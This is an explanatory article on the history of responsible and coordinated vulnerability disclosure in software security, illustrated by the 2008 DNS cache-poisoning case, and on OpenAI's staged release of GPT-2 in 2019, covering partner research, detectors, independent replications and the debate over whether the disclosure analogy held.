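# Responsible disclosure and the release of generative AI models

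## How software flaws are disclosed, and what the practice depends on

Responsible disclosure is a practice in computer security in which a person who finds a flaw in a product tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. Many security organisations now prefer to call it coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the product would not normally allow, such as learning another person's private email address or taking control of a computer. In 2019 OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" for its decision to hold back GPT-2, a model that generates text, and AI developers have since delayed or restricted other models for similar reasons. The security practice grew out of a long dispute over whether anyone should publish software flaws at all.

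Disclosure can involve three roles. The finder discovers the flaw. The vendor, which may be a volunteer who maintains free software, makes or maintains the product and can fix it. An optional coordinator, a neutral body, passes information between them. In *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, an early attempt at a written standard, Christey and Wysopal (2002) write that a coordinator may have more credibility with a vendor than an unknown finder has, and can check the finder's claims and settle disputes. A coordinator also looks for other vendors whose products have the same flaw, since many products share code.

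The oldest coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Carnegie Mellon University established it in November 1988, according to *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history of disclosure terms by the disclose.io project. The university was responding to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that had just infected several thousand computers.

### From private reports to public deadlines

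In the early years of computer networks, people who found a software flaw usually told the vendor quietly. Once CERT/CC existed, they could report the flaw there instead. CERT/CC would check the report, alert the vendor, and publish the details when a fix was available. In *Full Disclosure*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) describes how this arrangement let vendors postpone publication indefinitely by postponing the fix. He recalls that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and that many flaws went unfixed for years.

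Researchers also disagreed about how much to tell one another. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes Zardoz, a closed mailing list that began in 1989, where cautious members only hinted at new bugs. Some members thought the list was useless without full instructions, while others feared that the instructions would fall into the wrong hands. Bugtraq, a public mailing list whose surviving archive goes back at least to November 1993, became a main venue for those who wanted everything made public. Their position became known as full disclosure, in which the finder publishes the flaw to everyone at once, often with working attack code, and gives the vendor a day's notice or none.

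Schneier compared secrecy and full disclosure using what he called the window of exposure, a graph of the danger from one flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw, grows as knowledge of it spreads, and jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw automatically and that people with no skill can run. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many users do not install patches. The total exposure is the area under the curve. Advocates of secrecy hoped to keep the curve low by limiting who knew about the flaw. Advocates of full disclosure accepted a higher curve in the hope that publicity would force the vendor to act and make it much shorter.

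By 2000 several people were looking for a rule between the two. In June of that year the pseudonymous researcher rain forest puppy (2000), in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, told Bugtraq's readers that vendors kept complaining of having had no chance to respond, or of an "unwritten" standard of advance notice, so he wrote one down. He released a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (2000), in October, after readers had sent more than 400 suggestions. Under it a vendor has five working days to reply to the finder and must then send a status report at least every five working days. A vendor who stays silent can expect the flaw to be published. A vendor who stays in contact can have as long as the repair reasonably takes, though people often misread the policy as giving only five days for the repair. He reminded vendors who wanted more that they were not, strictly,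 entitled to any notice.

CERT/CC changed its own rule in the same month. From 9 October, it would publish every vulnerability it received 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if there was evidence that attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the flaw required changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC also declined to distribute exploits because, it argued, they harm many more people than they help.

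In explaining the policy, CERT/CC wrote that without a qualified body to publish flaws, researchers often felt they had no choice but to go public themselves to coerce the vendor. This supports Schneier's account, and it comes from the organisation that had run the older system. CERT/CC judged that 45 days was already demanding for a large organisation and that a shorter window would not realistically help.

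### The quarrel over "information anarchy"

The argument resumed in 2001, after a year of destructive worms. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) blamed the security community. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. He named five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) and observed that each one attacked flaws for which somebody had already published step-by-step instructions. Some of the worms reused the published code and file names. He argued that administrators did not need such instructions, any more than a person with a headache needs to know how to cause one before taking an aspirin, and that they needed only the patch and a description of what the flaw could do to them.

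Culp gives strong evidence that the worms' writers copied published work, but he also reports in the same essay that vendors had issued patches for these flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few users had installed them. This weakens the conclusion he drew from the copying, because secrecy about the details might have made the worms harder to write but would not have protected the unpatched machines from an attacker who worked out the flaw alone.

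Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre. Schneier replied the following month that in this case there was a fire, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone mentions it. He also argued that the case for secrecy wrongly assumes the researcher who reports a flaw is the first to know of it. Attackers sometimes share a flaw for months or years before the vendor learns of it. Vendors, including Microsoft, also habitually dismissed vague reports as unreal and precise ones as theoretical until someone produced working code.

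The two men agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Schneier favoured giving the vendor advance notice and thought it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair, such as air traffic control. They still disagreed about whether researchers should eventually publish technical detail, and whether the vendor's pace should determine the date. Schneier wanted researchers who found a flaw to announce that they would publish in a few weeks "and then stick to that promise."

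### A written process and a change of name

In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to turn this middle ground into a standard. They submitted their draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical standards of the internet. It divides the life of a flaw into seven phases:

1. Latent flaw: the flaw enters the product during design, development or installation, and nobody has noticed it.
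2. Discovery: one or more people find it.
3. Notification: the finder sends the vendor all known details, including any code that demonstrates the flaw. The vendor confirms receipt within 7 days, and a member of staff gives a clear response within 10.
4. Validation: the vendor tries to reproduce the flaw, and checks the product for similar ones.
5. Resolution: the vendor locates the cause, writes a patch or workaround and tests it, with a target of 30 days from the first report.
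6. Release: the parties agree on a date and publish the flaw together with the remedy.
7. Follow-up: anyone may examine whether the remedy works.

A vendor who misses the 30 days must give specific reasons, and the finder should grant more time if the vendor is acting in good faith. After the patch comes out, the vendor may ask the finder to withhold technical details for a grace period of up to 30 days, so that customers can install the patch first. Christey and Wysopal warned vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an attack, because anyone who has the patch can compare the new code with the old and infer what was wrong.

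The draft expired without becoming a standard, but its vocabulary stayed in use. Christey and Wysopal had used "responsible" to mean only that people followed a formal, repeatable process. Many readers took it as a moral judgment on anyone who did not. CERT/CC came to regard the word as too vague, and as a distraction from the flaw because it focused attention on who was good or bad.

The International Organization for Standardization dropped the word "responsible" from the title of its draft disclosure standard in April 2010, according to *Listening on all ports*, by the Microsoft employee k8em0. That July, Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), saying it hoped to leave behind an "endless debate". The practice itself changed little, and Mike Reavey, then head of the Microsoft Security Response Center,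 conceded in Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that this was no drastic departure.

### Ninety days, and why a deadline works

The best-known deadline today is the 90 days that Google's Project Zero gives vendors. Google announced the project in July 2014 as a team of researchers who look for unknown flaws in any company's software, including Google's own. Early in 2015 the team published details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's patch was due, and critics complained that Google had endangered users for the sake of a rule. In February 2015 Google formalised the 90-day deadline and added a 14-day grace period.

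Paganini (2021), in *Google Project Zero updates vulnerability disclosure policy moving to a "90+30" model*, reports that Google later added 30 days for users to install a patch before the technical details are published. Under the current rule, if a vendor issues a fix within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If there is no fix, it publishes the report at the 90-day deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). Some software projects adopted shorter windows in 2026, but *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of pending reports, still shows 90 days for flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

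A deadline works by making the vendor, and not only its users, bear the consequences of delay. Repairing a flaw takes engineering time, and leaving an unpublicized flaw unrepaired does the vendor no harm, at least until an attack. Meanwhile, users carry the risk without knowing it. Once the finder has fixed a publication date, the vendor's customers will learn on that day that the product has a flaw and, if the vendor has done nothing, that no patch exists. The finder has to set the date in advance and be willing to keep it, or the vendor can bargain for extensions and keep putting off the repair.

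This pressure also has drawbacks. When a vendor misses the date, publication puts users at greater risk through no fault of their own. Christey and Wysopal also warned that a vendor under pressure may ship a patch without enough testing, and that the patch may then disrupt more systems than necessary. Most policies include exceptions to try to limit these harms without returning control of the date to the vendor.

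Whether a finder can set a disclosure deadline depends on the finder's relationship to the developer. One common scheme distinguishes first-, second- and third-party assessors. First-party assessors work inside the organisation that developed the product. Second-party assessors are outsiders who test by agreement with the developer, such as a contracted security firm. Third-party assessors are independent of the developer. Usage varies, and some writers call any outside finder "second-party". Under the definitions above, Project Zero is a first-party assessor when it examines Google's own products and a third-party assessor when it examines Apple's. An employer decides what happens to its staff's findings, and a contract may bar hired testers from disclosing theirs, but an independent finder is free to set a deadline.

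### One flaw from discovery to publication

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as mit.edu into the numerical address of a machine. Internet providers run computers called name servers that do this for their customers. When a name server does not have an address stored, it queries other servers and stores the answer for a set time. An attacker who sends a forged answer before the real one arrives can make the server store a false address and direct its users to the attacker's machine. This attack, known as cache poisoning, was already an old problem by 2008.

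Two things limited the attack. Each question carries a random 16-bit number that the answer must repeat. With 65,536 possible numbers, an attacker needs 32,768 guesses on average. Once the real answer arrives, the server stores it and stops asking, so the attacker gets only a few guesses before a long wait.

Early in 2008, while looking for a faster way to deliver video, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker did not have to wait for a stored answer to expire. The attacker asks the server for names that do not exist, such as 1.google.com, 2.google.com and 3.google.com. None of these is in storage, so each request gives the attacker another chance to deliver a forged answer before the real one arrives. One success is enough, because the forged answer can name the attacker's server as the authority for all names that end in google.com. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw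 at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) reports that Kaminsky's test attacks succeeded in as little as ten seconds.

Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, president of the non-profit organisation that maintains the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the flaw within a minute and told Kaminsky never to describe it over an unsecured mobile phone again. The flaw was in the design of DNS itself, so it affected many vendors' products at once. According to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*, sixteen experts and vendors' engineers met at a Microsoft office in Redmond, Washington, on 31 March 2008. Many had travelled there without knowing why.

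The group chose a stopgap in which a server would send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels through which a computer communicates. An attacker would then have to guess the port as well as the 16-bit number, which raises the possible combinations from about 65,000 (2^16) to nearly 4.3 billion (2^32). The patch also helped to disguise the problem. Port randomisation makes every sort of forged answer harder, so a person who studied the patch would not immediately see Kaminsky's trick.

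CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure, and the dates in its *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) show that some vendors had much less time than others to prepare a patch. Hewlett-Packard and several others heard about the flaw on 21 April, 78 days before the joint release on 8 July. Cisco heard on 1 May, Apple on 5 May, and the makers of Gentoo Linux on 6 June, with 32 days left. All had to release their patches on the same day because attackers could study one vendor's patch and use what they learned against the other vendors' customers.

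Kaminsky then announced that a serious flaw existed but withheld the details, an approach CERT/CC calls limited disclosure. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days. He would explain everything on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

The request met resistance. Administrators had to decide whether to patch a system their whole organisation depended on, although nobody would tell them what the patch was for and it did not work properly with some firewalls. Some researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Two prominent doubters, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, changed their minds only after Kaminsky told them the details privately.

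In *DNS Speculation* (2008), the German researcher Halvar Flake raised a deeper objection. He supposed that a person with some background in security would need N days to work out the flaw, while a clever criminal with money at stake might need only N/4. If everyone keeps quiet, nobody learns how large N is, and users may believe they have a month when they have a day. Flake had been reading an introductory text on DNS for a few minutes every other evening, and on 21 July he published his own guess at the flaw, which he said was almost certainly wrong.

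The other researcher's guess was close enough to the actual flaw. Ptacek's firm, Matasano, had an article on the flaw ready for the day of Kaminsky's talk, but accidentally published it on its blog the same day as the guess. CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date* reproduces Ptacek's apology, in which he admitted that the article had confirmed the other researcher's results. Matasano quickly removed it, but copies had already spread. The flaw had stayed secret for 13 days after the patch's release. By CircleID's chronology, attack code was public on 23 July and reports of possible attacks followed on 28 July. In one of the earliest, the attackers used some of AT&T's servers to show people a fake Google home page filled with the attackers' own advertisements.

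Many systems were still vulnerable after the period of secrecy ended. *Kaminsky (finally) provides DNS flaw details* (Vamosi, 2008) reports that 86 percent of people who tested their systems on Kaminsky's website between 8 and 13 July were vulnerable, compared with 52 percent on 24 July. These people had heard of the problem and cared enough to check. The later figure also includes three days of alarm after the leak, so the period of secrecy does not account for all of the improvement. At Black Hat, Kaminsky said that 30 to 40 percent of the internet's name servers were still unpatched.

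The earlier, stricter secrecy among vendors worked better. It held for more than three months, and patches were ready before any attack that the participants knew of. Even so, Kaminsky may not have been the only one to find the flaw. Schneier later added a note to *The DNS Vulnerability* (2008) saying that someone else had discovered it first. Rediscovery occurs when two parties independently find the same flaw, and a finder who keeps quiet cannot tell whether it has happened.

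### Six conditions

Disclosure of this kind can protect users only under certain conditions. The policies and the DNS case point to six.

1. The finder can state the flaw and others can reproduce it. Christey and Wysopal ask finders to make sure that a flaw is real and repeatable before they report it, and the vendor then repeats the test. Vendors can misjudge their own products. Force10 Networks, for example, first told CERT/CC that the DNS flaw did not affect its equipment, and later corrected itself. A repeatable test gives both sides a way to settle such questions, and to find out afterwards whether a patch has worked.

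2. Some party is able to fix it. Usually this is the vendor, but a vendor may refuse even to examine a product it no longer supports. No single organisation is in charge of an internet protocol, and the DNS repair depended heavily on whom Kaminsky and Vixie happened to know. A finder without those connections might have had nobody to tell who could act.

3. The fix removes the flaw. The DNS patch met this condition only in part. CERT/CC noted that it made attacks impractical but could not completely prevent them without a change to the protocol itself, such as a system of cryptographic signatures on the answers. When a repair only lengthens the odds against an attacker, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough for publication.

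4. The fix reaches the people who need it. Culp's worms spread through machines whose owners had ignored available patches. Automatic updates have since narrowed this gap; Google's Chrome browser checks for security updates every five hours. Elsewhere the path is longer. The maker of a chip may repair its driver, but the phone company must then build the repair into its own product and the owner must install it, and Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, counts a flaw as fixed only after that last step. To press on the companies in the middle, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it names the vendor and product within about a week of its report, without describing the flaw.

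5. There is a deadline. Besides putting pressure on the vendor, it limits the harm from rediscovery. Every week of waiting is a week in which an attacker may hold the same knowledge while users have no reason to take precautions.

6. The finder publishes at the end. Publication lets customers judge the product and lets other researchers test the patch and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Schneier gives an example of what happens otherwise. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's encryption system for digital video, and withheld it for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the problem theoretical and maintained that the system was secure. A company deciding whether to buy it had to take the word of one or the other.

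## GPT-2: OpenAI's staged release of 2019

OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a passage, and it can write by repeatedly adding a likely word. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it on text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had voted up.

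OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that GPT-2 could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree, although the researchers had trained it only to predict the next word. Its prose attracted more notice. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (October 2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof recalled that, given two sentences about unicorns living in the Andes, the model had produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI's researchers had picked their published samples by hand, and getting a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The model also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

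OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse, and write spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program able to write passable text in any quantity would make disinformation campaigns cheaper.

For this reason OpenAI released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, and called the arrangement "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but expected few organisations to do so at first and the AI community to gain time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but did not say when, or whether,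 it would release the full model.

### Four releases in nine months

In May, OpenAI adopted a plan for further releases that it called staged release. It would publish progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and study the effects of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, treats staged release as the approach from the beginning. But the February announcement contains no such plan, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the May decision as a revision.

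| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, a simple detector and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report, and a model agreement for sharing unreleased systems |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

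OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and those figures still appear in many accounts.

In May OpenAI judged the second version riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest. It also believed that many others could already train a model of that size. This second reason for release has little to do with the model's safety. Withholding a model protects people only briefly if others can soon build the same thing, and OpenAI gave this more weight as the year went on.

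### What the outside partners found

Starting in May, OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with selected outsiders. In August it named four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

The Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps and her collaborator Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, for which a person picked the better samples, 72 percent of one group of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. In the same post in which it released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

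Kreps and McCain then stopped selecting stories by hand, which would be impractical in a large spam campaign. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, each continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model.

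The gap between the last two scores was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote in November that the results made it "more inclined to release" the full model. The inference is reasonable, but a survey with 200 readers per version can easily miss a small difference, and Kreps and McCain expected this one to become significant with more readers. The full model's best stories were also somewhat better, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the next-largest version.

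The comparison also depended on what OpenAI had already released, because its baseline was the version that anyone had been able to download since August. The larger rise in credibility came with that earlier version, and the study that measured it dates from October, after its release. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one can approve a series of small changes without ever assessing their combined effect.

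The Cornell work appeared in a journal a year after the final release, as *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020). It reported that people were largely unable to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. This makes the danger look smaller than OpenAI had feared, at least when people read a single story once.

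Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) asked what a hostile group could do with GPT-2. Its researchers collected white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist writing. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the four sets, training it further on that small body of text so that it would imitate the writing. They then prompted each copy with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and fed the last sentence of each answer back in as the next prompt, three times.

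The fine-tuned copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorted the outputs by topic separated the ideologies fairly cleanly. The copies sometimes lapsed. The white supremacist one, for example, attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its theme, apparently because one of its sources had set out the opposing case to rebut it. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could produce usable propaganda. It did not test whether any extremist group wanted such propaganda or would find it better than writing its own.

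The other two partners had little influence on the decision. Oregon was developing "bias probes", prompts designed to bring out prejudices in the model's text. Texas was studying whether detectors still worked after someone fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject. In November, Solaiman and colleagues described both projects as still under way and gave no results.

In a Texas study, *Cross-Domain Detection of GPT-2-Generated Technical Text*, Rodriguez, Hay and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to spot machine-written abstracts of biomedical papers. The study came too late for OpenAI to use in 2019, although OpenAI had thanked one of the researchers in its report that year. Detectors trained only on the defenders' own training data reached 67 percent accuracy at best. When an expert labelled 100 examples of the attacker's output, accuracy rose to as much as 89 percent.

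### How independent the partners were

All four partners were second-party assessors. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI's agreement for such work allowed a partner to use the model only for approved research and not to pass it on. The partner had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner's legal liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was narrow.

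Someone who independently finds a software flaw does not need the vendor's approval to disclose it. The limit to safety grounds was a real protection, but OpenAI would also have decided what counted as a safety ground.

The working relationships were close too. OpenAI generated the stories that Kreps and McCain tested, and Miles Brundage, an OpenAI employee, co-wrote the published article. Kreps paid for the research herself and had early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. CTEC announced its report as "our work with OpenAI" on the day of an OpenAI release. None of this shows that OpenAI suppressed anything, and it published Middlebury's unwelcome result alongside Cornell's reassuring one. But readers had to trust OpenAI to publish unwelcome results, because no partner was free to act without OpenAI.

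### Detecting the text

A reliable way for readers or websites to recognise GPT-2's text would be the nearest thing to a patch. OpenAI worked on detection throughout 2019. Its first detector, released in May, correctly classified 88 percent of passages when the machine-written ones came from the smallest model, but only 74 percent when they came from the largest (guessing would score 50 percent). The detector it released in November was about 95 percent accurate on text from the full model.

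OpenAI said this was too low for the detector to be used alone. In August it had estimated that a working system would need to be right between 99.9 and 99.99 percent of the time, because most text online is written by people and even a small error rate produces many false accusations. If 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, a detector that is wrong 5 percent of the time on both human and machine text will catch 95 of them, but it will also flag 495 of the 9,900 human articles. More than four in five of the flagged articles would then be human-written. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the detector would flag only about 10 human articles.

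The person generating the text can make it harder to detect. Accuracy varied with the method the model used to choose each word, and the accuracy of one of OpenAI's early detectors fell to 76 percent after the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews. Researchers at Middlebury's CTEC found that fine-tuning also sharply reduced an existing detector's success, although their sample was small. That detector still almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so they suggested that if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have good reason to suspect the use of a language model.

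OpenAI concluded that websites would have to combine detectors with human judgment and metadata, such as how quickly an account writes or how many accounts share an internet address. Large platforms already used such signals against human-run campaigns. This was probably the strongest defence available and depended little on what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

Some of the detection work also bears on whether withholding the model impeded defenders. Detectors trained on text from a large model worked well on text from smaller ones, but the reverse was not true, so defenders needed samples from the full model. In May, OpenAI released about 250,000 samples for each version and sampling method without releasing the full model. But it could not supply samples from every fine-tuned copy an attacker might make, so researchers who wanted to prepare for those needed the model itself.

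### Why OpenAI released the full model

While its partners worked, OpenAI watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It divided possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills or resources, people able to build a malicious tool such as a spam program, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, from people who showed little technical understanding. The talk, which OpenAI attributed to the press coverage in February, had declined by mid-May. By November OpenAI had seen no code for misusing the model and no actual case of misuse.

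This evidence concerns the two lower tiers. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that state agencies are hard to observe, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, and that the staged release would mainly affect less capable attackers. For most of the year, the public had only the smaller versions. The absence of misuse suggests that those versions were not very useful to spammers, and is indirect evidence about the full model.

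OpenAI had also seen harmless uses of the model multiply. Programmers had built a tool that completed lines of code, and others were applying the model to grammar correction, games and poetry. OpenAI also no longer believed that keeping the model secret could work for long, because it had described the method and motivated people could repeat it.

Cornell's scores counted in favour of release. Middlebury's finding counted against it, but OpenAI, which had seen no sign of extremist groups trying to misuse the model, went ahead. An alarming finding from either partner might have changed the outcome, since OpenAI had said in August that partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plan.

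By the last stage OpenAI had partly changed its reason for waiting. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so holding back GPT-2 no longer kept text generators of its size from the public. OpenAI wrote in November that it had continued with the schedule anyway, to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

### The replications

Two attempts to rebuild the full model became public before OpenAI released it. The first was by Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. In June 2019 he wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model of the same size in about a week, on specialised processors that Google lends to researchers for free. He had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on the project. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason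 not to.

Leahy changed his mind after talking with other researchers, and according to Crootof he wanted to help establish norms for responsible release. His model also turned out to be poor. OpenAI helped him measure it, and in *Addendum* he compared it with GPT-2 on standard tests of text prediction, where a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67 on one test and 8.63 on another, while his copy scored 43.79 and 109.47. He doubted that his copy was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had released in February, though he thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

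His restraint is weak evidence that norms can keep people from releasing a dangerous model, because the model he withheld was not dangerous. His failure is better evidence that replication, though possible, was not automatic. He had as much computing power as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but small differences in the training still ruined the result.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling, succeeded in replicating GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, written with colleagues, describes how the team adapted the code of another published model and rebuilt the dataset from Reddit links. Google again supplied the computing power, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. On most tests the copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2. The team had tried several times to reach GPT-2's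 developers with technical questions, without success.

Two students published their replication of GPT-2 for anyone to download. They reasoned that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, and they had just shown that it was not. They also argued that large language models were the best available tool for recognising text from other such models. Cohen, one of the students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

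From late August, people could get a 1.5-billion-parameter model like GPT-2, while OpenAI kept its own private for roughly two more months. By then, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 to some extent. It wrote that it had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had progressed, because laboratories keep unpublished work to themselves. A developer needs this information to decide how long to delay a release. Security researchers face a similar uncertainty about whether someone else will rediscover a vulnerability they have found.

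Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, listed the replication as a security case under "model theft". The label is odd because the students had used published information and open-source parts.

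### Did the comparison with software hold?

Within weeks of the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, objected to the term "responsible disclosure". It wrote that OpenAI had no vendor to notify, because no company could fix the public's tendency to believe a plausible article. The EFF argued that the weakness lay in society, which had to learn about it in order to adapt. OpenAI had also given no date for publication. The EFF added that waiting would not reduce the danger, which would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work.

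The point about the vendor still held at the end of 2019, because nobody had issued a fix and OpenAI's best detector fell far short of the company's own standard. The complaint about the missing date was correct in February but less so after OpenAI adopted staged release in May. In November OpenAI published everything it had promised, though it had never committed to a date.

The EFF's argument that waiting was useless was less convincing, because researchers made some progress during the nine months. They measured how readers responded to the text, built and compared detectors, and gave websites some idea of what to expect, partly using samples OpenAI had released in May. These gains were modest, and most did not depend on withholding the full model from the public. OpenAI also partly met the EFF's main recommendation to give academic researchers the full model, by giving a few of them access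 on terms it had written.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, was more sympathetic to OpenAI. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) compared the sudden release of a powerful text generator to a zero-day attack, which exploits a security flaw before the people at risk have had any time to prepare. He wrote that he was not sure he wanted "to promote a norm that zero-day threats are OK in AI".

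He then estimated how much time OpenAI would gain by delaying the release. Its previous model had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had ten times as many parameters, so it would need about 80 processors for a month, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that after false starts. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months. The estimate held up well. The Brown team put its computing cost at about $50,000 and published six months after the announcement.

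Howard's calculation also supports the best argument against the delay, which he made himself. The attacker he feared most was a foreign government trying to sway an election, and $100,000 is trivial to a government. A small organisation trying to understand or counter the threat might not be able to afford it. Withholding the model would therefore restrain the defenders but not the worst attacker. He ended by saying he did not know whether OpenAI should release it. By November, OpenAI's own monitoring gave some support to both his case for the delay and his case against it. The delay had given people time to prepare, but it had mainly restrained amateurs, who had shown little ability to use the model anyway.

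Crootof thought the argument over GPT-2 mattered less than the lack of any agreed way to settle such arguments. Machine-learning researchers expected one another to share their work, and very few ethical guidelines recognised that there might be reasons not to. She proposed that researchers weigh, among other things, who might suffer harm, how severe and lasting it would be, whether anyone could limit or reverse it, and what people would lose if the work stayed private. She also warned against assuming that caution has no drawbacks. A developer who always waits, because work can be published later but not taken back, will never publish.

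Crootof credited OpenAI with already influencing others. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot, the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, and the makers of a similar model called Grover initially withheld their largest version. Leahy is another example. But the Brown students knew OpenAI's reasons and disagreed with them, and a norm of this kind fails if one capable group declines to follow it. By November, OpenAI had set an example for other laboratories, but the agreed principles Crootof wanted did not yet exist.

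### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many academics suspected that OpenAI was keeping GPT-2 secret to make it sound more impressive. Howard reported that specialists in language processing held this view and saw nothing new in the model beyond its size. Others joked that the laboratory should rename itself "ClosedAI". The EFF pointed out that OpenAI had let a small number of journalists use the full model before the announcement, while researchers had no access. Headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed, and outside experts could not check whether the alarm was justified.

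Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, responded to the criticism in MIT Technology Review that August. He said that if researchers one day build far more capable systems, they will need precedents for handling them, and that OpenAI had to create some because none existed. By this reasoning, the staged release could be worthwhile even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that the staged release had achieved little in this case because the work was so easy to repeat, but that it might set a useful precedent.

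Clark's answer explains why a laboratory would rehearse caution on a fairly weak model, but not why journalists had access before independent researchers, and the critics were right on that point. Their view of OpenAI's motives is harder to test. Crootof called this the pretext problem, in which a developer may exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She proposed that developers describe what a system can do, and why they are withholding it, in enough detail for others to judge. In February OpenAI gave a short list of possible misuses. By November, about when the decision to withhold the model stopped mattering, OpenAI had published enough evidence for outsiders to judge it.

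### Finder, vendor and publisher at once

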